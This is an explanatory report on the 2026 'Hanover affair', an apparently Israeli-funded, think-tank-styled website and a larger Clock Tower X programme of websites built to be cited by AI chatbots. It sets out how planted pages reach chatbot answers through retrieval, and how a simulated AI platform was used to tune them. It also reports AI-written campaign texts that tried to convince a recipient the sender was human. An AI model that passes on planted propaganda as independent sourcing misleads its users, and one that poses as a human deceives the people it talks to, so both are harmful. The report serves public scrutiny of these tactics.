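# The Hanover affair: an Israeli-funded website written to be cited by AI chatbots

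## What the Hanover affair is and how it came to light

The Hanover affair is the exposure, in August 2026, of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that looked like an American think tank but was publicity work for the Israeli government. Piro, a small New York agency, runs the site for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. It does so through Havas Media Germany, a Frankfurt company that hires American firms on LaPam's behalf. Most of Hanover's reports deal with Gaza, the Israeli military or antisemitism. Reporters who read them concluded that Piro was writing at least partly for chatbots such as ChatGPT, which search the web and pass on what they find to people who may never open the page.

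Piro named its Israeli client in public filings with the US Department of Justice. The evidence that the website was meant to influence AI chatbots is strong but indirect. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* pointed out that Piro's agreement doesn't mention influencing AI, and Daniel Rosenberg, one of Piro's two founders, told Politico that the job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record". But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". A month before Responsible Statecraft's article, Rosenberg advertised the service on LinkedIn, writing that the agency had spent months working out how chatbots put together their answers about a brand.

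Governments often pay for favourable publicity, but the Israeli-funded site Hanover drew attention because it was disguised and published so quickly. The Guardian counted 124 reports in nine days, according to Wullman (2026) in *124 reports in nine days*, written for the Israeli news site Ynet. When Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity neutral questions, both cited Hanover.

### Hasbara and the law on foreign agents

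Israelis call this kind of work *hasbara*, a Hebrew word that means roughly "explaining" and covers the state's efforts to win over foreign publics. Officials use it to mean public diplomacy, while critics tend to use it to mean propaganda. Its familiar tools are official spokespeople, public relations campaigns and advertisements. In *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, an article for the left-wing +972 Magazine, Porath (2026) describes a newer one, an intensive effort to influence what AI models tell people about Israel and its military. Porath connects the shift to a collapse in Israel's standing abroad, above all since the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, repeating a Politico figure, puts Israeli spending on American opinion since 2023 at $100 million or more, only part of it on material for chatbots.

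Hanover followed a larger campaign of the same kind. In September 2025 Israel hired Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. By April 2026, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale was leading a multimillion-dollar effort to change how AI platforms portray Israel. He runs that work through his firm, Clock Tower X. The reporters who came across Hanover in August could therefore compare it with this earlier campaign.

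The affair came to light partly because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda and influence campaigns, according to the law firm Saul Ewing (2026). The Act generally allows people to do political or publicity work for a foreign government if they register with the Justice Department, name the client and file the material. The public can then read the files online and judge the message knowing who sent it.

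Piro ticked the box for political activities on Exhibit B, a form describing the work. Piro filed it with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), a form identifying the client. A footnote to Exhibit B gives the Act's broad definition of political activities, which covers anything that a person believes or intends will influence any section of the American public on US policy or on the political interests of a foreign government. The Jerusalem Post, which reviewed the filings itself, cautioned that ticking the box does not by itself indicate electioneering.

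### Two routes into a chatbot's answer

Chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is off. After many rounds, the model can write fluently and has picked up much of the information in its training data. That information is spread across the internal numbers, with no reliable record of which page it came from. Training data also has an end date, so training gives the model no information about pages published later.

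Retrieval fills that gap. When a question calls for fresh or specific information, the chatbot queries a search engine, picks some of the results and copies passages from them into the model's input, alongside the question. The model then writes its answer from this input, usually adding links. The model itself doesn't change. If another user asks the same question, the chatbot searches again and may find different pages.

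Someone planting material can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval within days of publishing a page, but the page has to appear in the search results each time, and the link lets a careful reader see where the claim came from. If the page disappears or the chatbot's operator blocks the site, most of its influence ends. Planting material in training data is slower and less certain, because a developer must collect the page, keep it after filtering and train a new model on it. Once a model has been trained on the material, though, the material carries no link to its source and is hard to remove.

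The first sightings of Hanover in chatbots' answers almost certainly came from retrieval, because Politico reported them eight days after the burst of publishing began, and developers do not train and release a new model on week-old pages. Press accounts often confuse retrieval with training. The campaign seems meant to shape what language models "absorbed and reproduced", as Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) puts it, but only "reproduced" fits what Politico saw. Responsible Statecraft mentions "LLM poisoning" as a name for the practice, which also suggests training, since researchers normally use "poisoning" for tampering with training data. Marketers use the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use and cite them.

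### What a visitor saw

A visitor to Hanover's website in mid-August would have had little reason to suspect it was advertising. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank", down to the generic name and the red, white and blue colour scheme. Its reports had footnotes and tables of contents, and many had graphs.

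The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), a page that Piro filed on 11 August, has a masthead with tabs for research, methodology and an "about" page above the headline, and a row of topic tags such as "International Law" and "Rome Statute" below it. The text opens with the statement that no court has entered a verdict. Nearly every headline was a question like this one, which a person might type into a chatbot.

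The reports had no bylines, and the site listed no staff or street address. Wullman, following the Guardian, reported that the institute does not seem to exist as a legal entity anywhere. Its terms of use place it under the law of "the state in which the Institute is established" but do not name the state.

The "about" page described the institute's subject as "the inputs fueling antisemitism in the United States". It also said that an unnamed founder, at age ten, asked his grandmother's husband about the number tattooed on his arm and learned that the man had survived Auschwitz. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes the passage. Piro's filings don't identify this founder or any of the researchers, so the site is the only source for the story.

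Responsible Statecraft described all the reports as about Israel and Palestine, and nearly all of them are. One exception among Piro's filings is the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which reports that the leading chatbots show measurable bias against racial, ethnic and religious groups.

Hanover disclosed its backers, though several headlines called it a fake think tank. According to a line at the foot of the page, Piro distributed the material for Havas Media Germany on behalf of LaPam. The Jerusalem Post found that Hanover also openly described itself on the site as government-funded and explained that it therefore does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". On the "about" page, Hanover defended the missing bylines as normal for institutional publishers and as a protection against harassment, and argued that a finding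 should stand on its sources.

Porath, however, writes that the website originally claimed to have no outside funding. If so, the wording must have changed early, because Politico had seen the footer by 14 August.

Despite the disclosure, the site's name, layout and footnotes all suggest a research institute, and a reader has to scroll to the bottom or open a second page to learn otherwise. FARA's drafters in 1938 had in mind readers who would hold the pamphlet itself, but someone who reads Hanover's figures in a chatbot's answer won't see the disclosure unless the chatbot includes it.

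### From registration to exposure

Piro's agreement with Havas Media Germany dates from 30 April 2026, and the agency registered on 2 June. On the U.S. Department of Justice's *Registration Statement* (2026), it described its services as strategic communications and media relations. According to The Jerusalem Post, it expected to distribute material through websites and short-form video platforms but had not yet decided which ones. Video production took the largest share of the budget, so an outsider who read those papers in June would have expected a video campaign.

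A second, much smaller work order followed on 20 July, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. The burst of publishing began on 6 August. It is less clear when Hanover itself began. According to Porath, the website went live in early August, but the report on racial bias in language models is dated 25 June, with a note that it was updated on 6 August. Somebody may have been writing Hanover reports weeks before the July order, or may have backdated this one.

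Piro began sending the reports to the Justice Department on 7 August, as FARA requires, which is how the press found them. On 14 August Politico published an investigation that NoonPost attributes to Jacob Wendler. The public relations consultant Malouf reprints much of it in *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* Piro had disclosed in the filings that more than a dozen Hanover articles belonged to the July work order. Politico also noted the site's question headlines, its lack of authors, and technical traces of Res, a Seattle start-up that helps companies get AI models to recommend them. A copy of Hanover's homepage was on Res's own site, but became unavailable after Politico asked Res for comment.

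Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine on US foreign policy, then examined the site as it stood on 16 August and got NewsGuard's opinion of it. 404 Media, a technology outlet, looked into how Piro markets its services, but mistakenly called Hanover the registered foreign agent. The registrant is Piro, and Hanover is a name on material that Piro distributes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI systems, lists the affair as incident 1659 and dates it to the day of Politico's report. The Guardian's investigation, published on 26 August, provided the systematic counts that most later accounts repeat, including Wullman's of 27 August. Malouf criticised the industry, arguing that its own professional bodies treat this kind of AI manipulation as unethical, and urged Havas's staff in the Middle East to protest.

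The phrase "Hanover affair" comes from an opinion article that Al Jazeera published on 4 September, with a notice that the views do not necessarily reflect its editorial stance. The author argues that propaganda now targets the systems that inform the public. The article draws on other outlets' investigations, so it is not independent evidence about Piro or LaPam.

The argument has some truth, but it needs qualifying. Lee thought the site was meant to reach curious Americans through ordinary search engines as well as chatbots. Piro's sales page, quoted by 404 Media, refers to "two audiences", the engine that recommends a client and the person who believes the recommendation. The public is therefore still the target, and chatbots are a new way to reach it. Margaret DeReus, who directs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian organisation, saw even less novelty in Hanover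 and told 404 Media that it was only the latest version of what Israel had done for decades.

The work continued, at least for a time, after Politico's report on 14 August. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's filing list, Piro filed sixteen more sets of informational materials on 23 August and further ones on 26 and 31 August and on 2 and 4 September. The list has no titles, so some of these may not be Hanover reports, though Hanover states that Piro files every report it publishes. It is less clear what happened to the site later in the autumn. Porath still linked to it on 6 October, which is weak evidence that it was online but doesn't indicate whether anyone was still adding to it.

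## The contracts and what the US filings disclose

Piro's filings with the US Justice Department show the Israeli account passing from LaPam to a small agency in Manhattan. They list the agreed price and several people who took on the work, but don't identify anyone as the author of a Hanover report.

### From LaPam to Piro

Piro listed its client as "Havas Media Germany GmbH on behalf of the Israel Government Advertising Agency (LaPam)" in exhibits it filed with the U.S. Department of Justice on 2 June 2026. The attached contract is a work order on Havas's letterhead. Piro had to disclose its own terms with Havas, but the exhibits don't include the terms between Havas and LaPam, so they don't show what Havas earns as the middleman.

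The form has a space for the name and title of each official the agency deals with. Piro named Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz but gave no titles. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) identifies Shayovitch, whose surname it spells slightly differently, as chief of staff at Israel's Foreign Ministry and a contact for Project 545, a broader communications effort. If that is right, the ministry was probably involved from the start, although the June papers list only LaPam as the government client.

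Piro is a New York corporation formed in 2010. Its founders, Daniel Rosenberg and Timothy Piper, each own half, and the agency told the U.S. Department of Justice that it had no outside investors. It listed the founders and Carlos Cruz as working on the account. Rosenberg has a background in film, which fits the first contract well, and Responsible Statecraft describes him as the producer of Spike Lee's *Inside Man*.

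### The $900,000 video pilot

Havas's work order of 30 April has the title "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and comes to $900,000.

| Item | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and content development | $190,000 | Audience research, messaging, test design, scripts, managing review and approval |
| Production oversight and creative direction | $80,000 | Supervising the videos, quality and compliance checks |
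| Production costs | $400,000 | Directors, crews, on-camera talent, locations, equipment, editing, music |
| Distribution advice and evaluation | $95,000 | Launch advice, performance monitoring, final evaluation |
| Strategy and media consultation | $35,000 | Choice of platforms, coordination with media buyers |
| Measurement and analytics | $100,000 | An outside measurement firm, tracking, data analysis |

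Making and supervising the videos accounts for $480,000, or 53 per cent of the total, and some of the strategy money was for scripts. The plan resembles an ordinary advertising test, in which an agency divides the audience into groups, makes several versions of a message and measures which works best. The order has no line for buying advertising space but provides for coordination with a "designated media buying team", so any paid distribution probably had a separate budget.

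This order does not mention chatbots, search engines or websites, whereas Parscale's contract for Clock Tower X explicitly calls for results in GPT conversations. The phrase "content architecture" might be broad enough to cover written reports, but a budget for camera crews and music licences is poor evidence that Israel hired Piro in April to influence chatbots.

### The $100,000 order and Hai Tran

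The second order looks much more like Hanover. The Jerusalem Post found it in an amendment that Piro filed on 29 July. Under this "Fact-Based Content Initiative", dated 20 July, Piro would research, write and distribute "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects that the client and the Foreign Ministry identified. The price was $100,000, in two equal monthly instalments. This schedule suggests about two months of work, ending around 20 September unless Israel renewed the order.

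Piro also changed how it described its political activities. In June it wrote that they might include communications "intended to influence the U.S. public". The later wording, which 404 Media quotes, refers to "factual, source-supported informational materials intended to educate the U.S. public". The work falls under the same legal heading with either description.

People who do more than clerical work on such an account generally file their own short form. The form Piro (2026) filed for its co-founder Piper has spaces for the person's occupation, position and foreign principal, and for a detailed description of the services. Hai Tran filed one on 22 July, two days after the date of the second order. Tran registered as a Piro subcontractor with the title "Digital Strategist", for a flat fee of $50,000, and ticked the box for political activities.

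Tran's fee equals half of the July order, and the timing suggests it came out of that money. This is an inference, and the Jerusalem Post cautioned that the available filings don't establish that Tran worked on Hanover.

Ashira Solomon also filed a short form on 19 August, five days after Politico's report. The U.S. Department of Justice's online list of Piro's filings doesn't include Solomon's role. The form's file name ends in seven, so there may be others on the account besides Rosenberg, Piper, Cruz, Tran and Solomon, though a corrected form could also have used one of the numbers.

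### How much Israel paid, and for what

The two orders add up to $1 million in agreed work. They only set out what Havas agreed to pay, and on 2 June Piro declared that it had received no money for the account and spent none. Several outlets treated some or all of the $1 million as already paid, which the published filings don't support. Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro "has received $900,000", and 404 Media called both orders invoices and wrote that Havas had paid the additional $100,000.

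FARA requires agents to report their receipts and spending every six months, within 30 days of the end of each period. Piro's first such statement should therefore be due around the beginning of January 2027, and it should give better figures.

The outlets also disagree about when the second order appeared. 404 Media dates it to 20 June. The Jerusalem Post and Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, both give 20 July for the contract and 29 July for the filing. July is almost certainly right, and fits Tran's registration. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* places the records in August, which is when Piro began filing the reports.

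It is unclear how much of the $1 million went to Hanover. Politico tied some of Hanover's articles to the July order, but The Jerusalem Post pointed out that neither order is necessarily for Hanover alone, and that the $900,000 pilot may have produced other websites or videos that nobody has identified.

The Guardian counted 124 reports, according to Ynet. If the July order paid for all of them and nothing else, each cost about $800, or about $400 excluding Tran's fee. These rough figures suggest that a site like Hanover costs very little by the standards of government publicity. Everything-PR, citing the research group OpenSecrets, puts Israel-linked spending disclosed under FARA at $214.6 million from 2016 to 2025.

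### What the law requires of Hanover's pages

FARA requires an agency to register within ten days of becoming a foreign government's agent, and before it starts work. Piro registered 33 days after the date of its agreement. It may still have met the deadline, because Havas made all the dates in the order subject to "contract execution and client approval", and Piro declared that it had done no registrable work before 2 June.

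The agent must also send the Justice Department a copy of any "informational materials" within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. The law uses this term for written, visual and spoken matter in any medium, including web pages. The materials must carry a conspicuous statement that names the agent and the foreign principal and refers readers to the department for more information.

Hanover's notice has all of these elements, but its placement is more doubtful. In Hanover Institute's *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* (2026), a report on antisemitism at American universities, the notice is almost the last thing on the page, after the conclusion, the frequently asked questions, the list of sources, links to other reports, a newsletter form and several menus. The Justice Department's long-standing regulation on labelling calls for the statement to appear conspicuously at the beginning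 of the material. Its drafters had print and film in mind, so the department might accept something different on a website, but a notice this close to the bottom is hard to reconcile with that wording.

The notice is also narrow. A reader doesn't learn from it who wrote the report or how much Israel agreed to pay.

A labelling offence carries up to six months in prison, compared with up to five years for wilfully failing to register. Lawyers disagree about how keen the government is to enforce these rules. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) calls reduced emphasis on enforcement the theme of 2025. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

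*DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, by the Holtzman Vogel lawyers Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, takes nearly the opposite view and says the Justice Department is becoming "increasingly aggressive". The two accounts may cover different periods, since Saul Ewing reviewed a single year. Piro did register, and on either account a badly placed footer would be minor compared with a failure to do so.

### Did Piro file every report?

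Hanover states that Piro files every report with the Justice Department. The department's list neither confirms nor disproves this. Piro numbers its filings of informational materials, and the highest number on the list is 60, on 4 September. That is about half of the 124 reports the Guardian counted. *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* is the only report in filing number 19. If the other filings also hold one report each, dozens of reports are missing.

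Piro may have put several reports into some of the later filings. The Jerusalem Post counted more than 30 new reports on 12 August and more than 30 again on 13 August, but the list shows no filing on 12 August and only one each on 13 and 14 August. The next batch, of sixteen, came on 23 August. Unless the two single filings contain dozens of reports each, Piro either missed the 48-hour deadline for most of those reports or never filed them. Settling the question would require comparing each filing with the site.

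Piro filed some other papers promptly. Hanover Institute's *Do AIPAC-Backed Members of Congress Vote Differently on Israel Aid?* (2026), about the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, reached the department on 7 August, the date printed on it. The institute's *Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?* (2026), dated 10 August, arrived the next day.

It is unclear whether Piro filed the oldest reports on time. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy report on racial bias in language models, dated 25 June, is one of several dated before the July order. *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size* is dated 26 June and links to two more reports from 25 June, and Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) is dated 7 July. The filed copies of three of these reports show the dates in full, with a note that the reports were updated on 6 August. Piro filed all three on 7 August.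 If these pages were online in June and July as work for Israel, Piro filed them a month or more late. If they first appeared on 6 August, it filed them on time, but the printed dates are misleading.

A third possibility is that somebody started Hanover as a separate venture and brought it into the Israeli account later. Hanover's "about" page refers to an "original founder", so the site may have changed hands. According to NoonPost, its funding page says the institute stopped calling itself independent after the registered relationship began, which suggests that Hanover was not a government project from the start. Porath's report that the site once claimed to have no outside funding is also consistent with this possibility.

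Piro had already registered as Israel's agent on 2 June, three weeks before the earliest date on any of these reports. The story can therefore be true only if Hanover was outside the account until the July order, which nothing in the filings confirms.

### The dispute over concealment

Responsible Statecraft wrote that Hanover "is not a real think tank" and called the footer a "small disclaimer". Hanover says on its "about" page, quoted by 404 Media, that "accountability for the material is not anonymous", because the footer and the public register both name the distributor. This fairly answers the charge that Hanover hid its backer, since anyone who looked could find Piro and LaPam. It is a weaker defence of leaving the authors unnamed, because Piro's registration doesn't help readers check whether a researcher knows the subject or has a stake in it.

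Hanover also discloses other organisations' interests more fully than its own. Its report on universities takes its incident counts from the AMCHA Initiative, a group that monitors antisemitism on campuses. The report labels AMCHA an advocacy organisation in a chart caption, the methodology, the frequently asked questions and the list of sources. The methodology describes where the data came from and discusses limitations at length, but it never mentions that the publisher works for the Israeli government. An academic paper would normally include a funding statement alongside the article, but the only disclosure here is the notice in the footer.

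The dispute over Hanover's independence is about who controls the content. According to NoonPost, Hanover's funding page states that the funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve findings. The July order, as The Jerusalem Post describes it, covers Israel and other subjects "identified by the client and the ministry". If Hanover's reports fall under that order, as Politico reported, the funder had at least a contractual say in the topics. The April order paid Piro to manage a "content review and approval process", but that was for the video pilot, and the order doesn't specify who would approve the content. Nobody has published drafts or correspondence that would show how the arrangement worked in practice.

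Some evidence in Hanover's favor suggests that its funder did not approve every finding. Responsible Statecraft acknowledged that the reports sometimes contradict Israeli officials. *Foreign Funding, Protests, or Size*, for example, finds only a weak link between foreign donations to universities and antisemitic incidents, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has blamed foreign money.

But the report is dated almost a month before the July order, so Piro may have produced the later ones under different conditions. An occasional inconvenient finding also makes a publication more believable, which is useful to a government paying for persuasion. The report is weak evidence of independence, and the contract's wording on topics should count for more.

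Rosenberg confirmed to Politico that Israel had retained the agency and said the purpose was to counter "misinformation about Israel with verifiable information". In that reply, Rosenberg didn't address chatbots or the institute's appearance. Parscale has defended Clock Tower X by saying its activities are "explicitly disclosed in our FARA filings", according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

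The other parties have said less. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Havas, Hanover, Piro and the Israeli embassy in Washington did not answer Politico, but the same article printed Rosenberg's statement to Politico, so Piro did answer. Piro and Hanover did not reply to 404 Media. The Jerusalem Post also put questions to LaPam, and its article includes no answer from the agency.

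## The larger website programme run by Clock Tower X

Havas Media Germany hired Clock Tower X to work for Israel in September 2025, about seven months before Havas's agreement with Piro. The earlier contract explicitly mentions chatbots, so it is the clearest evidence that Israel was paying to influence AI answers before Hanover appeared. Clock Tower X's programme was far bigger than Piro's, but websites for chatbots were only one part of it, and probably not the most expensive part.

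### Project 545 and the first contract

In April 2025, before Clock Tower X was involved, Israel's Foreign Ministry hired SKDKnickerbocker (SKDK), a public relations firm close to the Democratic Party, for $600,000 through Havas. Shaw (2025) reported in *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that SKDK had planned to "flood the zone" with automated pro-Israel posts. SKDK denied doing any automated work and ended the contract. Clock Tower X drafted its own contract on 27 August, two days before SKDK cancelled its registration, and registered on 18 September.

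The firm's contact in Israel was Eran Shayovich, the Foreign Ministry official whom Piro later named in its papers. Responsible Statecraft found that Shayovich described himself on LinkedIn as leading "project 545", a campaign to "amplify Israel's strategic communication and public diplomacy efforts". NoonPost treats Project 545 as the broader programme behind Clock Tower X's work. The shared contact suggests that Piro's account belongs to it too, but the project's name comes from a LinkedIn profile rather than a contract, so it is unclear which firms are formally part of it.

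Clock Tower X was one of at least six companies that Israel hired within a year, according to Ynet's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Another, Show Faith by Works, had a budget of more than $3 million and planned to use phone locations to send pro-Israel messages to people at large churches. Its founder later said that most of the money had gone into a mobile museum instead.

Clock Tower X's first contract ran until 31 December 2025 and was worth $6 million, or $1.5 million a month. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 original pieces of video, graphics, audio or text, and 5,000 variants of them. It had to tailor at least 80 per cent of this content to Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards, on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

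The firm also promised 50 million paid impressions, or individual displays of an advertisement, a month. Shaw gives the agreed price as under $2 per thousand on average, so the monthly target would have cost less than $100,000, a small fraction of the fee. Clock Tower X also agreed to contribute matching funds of its own, but it is unclear whether it did.

These social media terms include a clause about chatbots, under which Clock Tower X would supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model ChatGPT is named after. The clause is clumsily worded, but it is almost certainly a promise to affect how chatbots present Israel. The contract also covered monthly search engine optimisation, which is work to move pages up the results of Google or Bing, using software from Market Brew. The Washington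 Examiner found that one measure of success was "sentiment movement" among the people the content reached.

### How the total reaches $46.5 million

The usual figure for the whole programme comes from a July 2026 investigation by the news site Drop Site. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which reproduces its opening, describes a "$46.5 million contract". NoonPost repeats the total, but after the first contract it lists only an expansion to $9 million and seven payments of $4.5 million each. These add up to $40.5 million, which is short of the total by $6 million, the value of the first contract.

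Reports disagree about a filing of 26 December 2025. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and Sludge, in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026), read it as raising the first contract from $6 million to $9 million, which would mean only $3 million in new money. The Washington Examiner instead described a second contract, with a lump sum of $6 million and an advertising budget of $3 million, that followed the original payments of $1.5 million a month. If the Examiner is right, the whole $9 million was new.

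Clock Tower X's receipts support the Examiner. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) reported that the firm had disclosed receiving over $15 million through Havas, which matches $6 million plus $9 million. That sum probably excludes the later payments, because Clock Tower X filed its half-yearly statement on 18 May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice list, and Havas's order for those payments is dated 2 June. The Wall Street Journal's figure of more than $45 million also fits the higher total but not the lower one.

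| Period | Agreed amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2025 | $6 million | Four payments of $1.5 million |
| Probably January to March 2026 | $9 million | $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising |
| April to October 2026 | $31.5 million | Seven payments of $4.5 million |
| Total | $46.5 million | |

The dates in the second row are inferred from the gap between the other two contracts. If they are right, the monthly rate doubled at the start of 2026 and rose another 50% in April.

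Clock Tower X (2026) filed the third order on 7 June, although the order's first payment covers April. Axios reported in April that Israel had recently renewed the contract, so the firm may have been working for some weeks before Havas issued the order. As with Piro, the total is what Havas agreed to pay. Only the first $15 million is confirmed by a published account of the firm's receipts.

The $46.5 million is a small part of Israel's public diplomacy budget, which The Intercept put at $730 million for 2026, up from $150 million in 2025. Clock Tower X's share of the 2026 figure would be between 5 and 6 per cent.

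### What the money bought

The $46.5 million Israel spent covered more than influencing chatbots. In a later article, Responsible Statecraft described it as covering mass texting and work with conservative media as well as the websites. The payment schedule for April to October labels all seven payments "Digital Advertising", and Clock Tower X described the work only as support for a national campaign against antisemitism. Neither gives a separate amount for websites.

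The Intercept found that Clock Tower X had passed on $13 million of the first $15 million to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies and just under $5 million to Portman Road Strategies, for placing material in the media, consulting, polling and advertising. Clock Tower X also spent over $500,000 on advertisements with a subsidiary of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster, and paid almost $500,000 to Three Tech, a software developer.

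SparkFire, an AI chatbot company, was paid to send Americans text messages, not to change what ChatGPT tells them. The messages came from "Emma", "Sarah" or "John" of a group called Friends for Peace and asked, for example, how peace talks with Iran would affect global security. AI software wrote the messages, and SparkFire stored the conversations and used them to target later ones. Beth Surdut, an artist who received a message in June, told the Wall Street Journal that the sender kept rephrasing her own words and tried to persuade her that it was a real person. SparkFire said that human staff take part throughout.

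SparkFire, Portman Road and Salem together account for about $11.5 million, which leaves roughly $3.5 million for everything else, including Clock Tower X's own fee. Some of Portman Road's share may also have gone to the websites. Its head, the Republican strategist Mike Shields, also leads Convergence Media, and 14 of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team worked there. The exact amount spent on the chatbot work therefore can't be determined, but it was probably a few million dollars at most out of the first $15 million.

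Even an exact figure wouldn't be a good guide to the market price of such work, because Parscale had interests on both sides of some of these deals. He is Salem's chief strategy officer, and his firm has invested in Market Brew. Salem and Parscale told the Wall Street Journal that they don't pay Salem's hosts to say anything specific about Israel.

### The websites

The Washington Examiner named eleven websites, the longest list that any outlet has published. Each has its own name and theme.

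| Website | Theme |
|---|---|
| Allyvia | Benefits of the alliance with Israel for Americans |
| Cognitura | How radical groups recruit members |
| Compassion Pulse | The human cost of war, in stories critical of Israel's enemies |
| Culturavia | Cultural and religious ties between the two countries |
| Econora | Economic cooperation |
| Fact Signal | Fact-checks of claims against Israel |
| Feeding You Fiction | Videos attacking press coverage of Gaza |
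| Innovascope | Israeli technology |
| Justorium | Legal arguments |
| Paxpoint | Israel as a country seeking peace |
| The Truth About Iran | Criticism of Iran |

Other outlets give lower numbers, partly because they counted different things at different times. Poulson listed nine "brands" early in 2026, of which eight are websites and one, Allies for Peace, is a YouTube channel. The list omits Cognitura, Compassion Pulse and The Truth About Iran, the last of which the Examiner described as new.

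Axios also counted nine, but its count covered the sites built with Market Brew to match how AI platforms select content. The Examiner's list has nine sites without Feeding You Fiction and The Truth About Iran, which look more like ordinary campaign pages, so Axios may have excluded those two. Drop Site counted ten in July, according to *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), Correio do Brasil's Portuguese version of its investigation, and may have left out one of the same two.

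Some of the content covers the most contested events of the war. One article claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another raises doubts about the death of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian whom Israeli forces killed in 2024. In January, Justorium published an article accusing Wikipedia's pages on Israel and Gaza of "coordinated bias". After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Sludge found that the sites presented the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979.

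Other pages have little to do with Gaza. An Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February argues that a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel would suit Donald Trump's approach to foreign policy. Paxpoint wrote about a gas deal between Israel and Egypt.

Drop Site argued that the main audience for these sites is "not even humans", because most of them average a few hundred visitors a month. The low traffic is good evidence that the sites would be a poor investment if human visitors were the only aim. But Clock Tower X did try to attract people. SparkFire's messages often included links to the websites, and in April an email from an Allyvia address promoted The Truth About Iran. Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025), a copy of that site's page from November, has a video and a form asking visitors for their name, email address and phone number, neither of which would help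 influence a chatbot.

### Market Brew's simulated AI platform

Market Brew makes software that models how search engines rank pages. For the Israeli account, its staff wanted to know which pages a chatbot would use as sources. They told Axios that they built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the websites' content.

An imitation is easier to run tests on than a real chatbot. Chatbot companies don't publish exactly how their systems choose sources, and the same question can bring up different pages from one day to the next. With a copy it controls, a team can change one feature of a page, such as its headings, and run the same question again to see whether the copy now picks that page.

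Market Brew's team concluded that an AI platform is most likely to pick up information that is well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. This is plausible, but the test could only show what Market Brew's imitation of such a platform selected. If Market Brew guessed wrong about how ChatGPT or Gemini selects pages, it would have tuned the websites to a system that works differently from the real ones. Parscale's team told Axios that popular chatbots were using information from the sites but declined to provide data. Journalists who later questioned real chatbots got mixed results.

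Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that a company can structure and source its information so that a chatbot is more likely to retrieve it when somebody asks a question. He described this as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". He called it a misconception that anyone can "influence or persuade AI systems directly".

Stouffer's distinction describes retrieval accurately, but it matters less to the person reading the answer, because whoever supplies more of the retrieved passages can change the answer without changing the model itself. Clock Tower X's contract promised "framing results", which goes well beyond eligibility.

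### How the programme compares with Hanover

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the websites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in AI systems. By contrast, Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg didn't mention chatbots in a statement to Politico.

Clock Tower X also had a more specific human audience, young conservatives. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry official told Time magazine that one aim was to stop them drifting away from Israel, and Parscale acknowledged it. Hanover's question headlines, by contrast, would suit almost anyone curious about Gaza.

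The contracts differ in the same way. Clock Tower X's first agreement has the clause on GPT conversations, while neither of Piro's known orders mentions AI. This omission is only weak evidence that Hanover had another purpose, because Havas's June 2026 order to Clock Tower X doesn't mention chatbots either, though the firm was still publishing its websites at that time.

Clock Tower X's programme is much larger in money, at $46.5 million against Hanover's $1 million, but the gap in written output is smaller. Its sites published hundreds of posts between October 2025 and July 2026, compared with the 124 Hanover reports that Wullman cited. Hanover put everything under one name, while Parscale's team spread its articles across sites that look unrelated. A chatbot or a reader could treat similar points on several of these sites as independent agreement.

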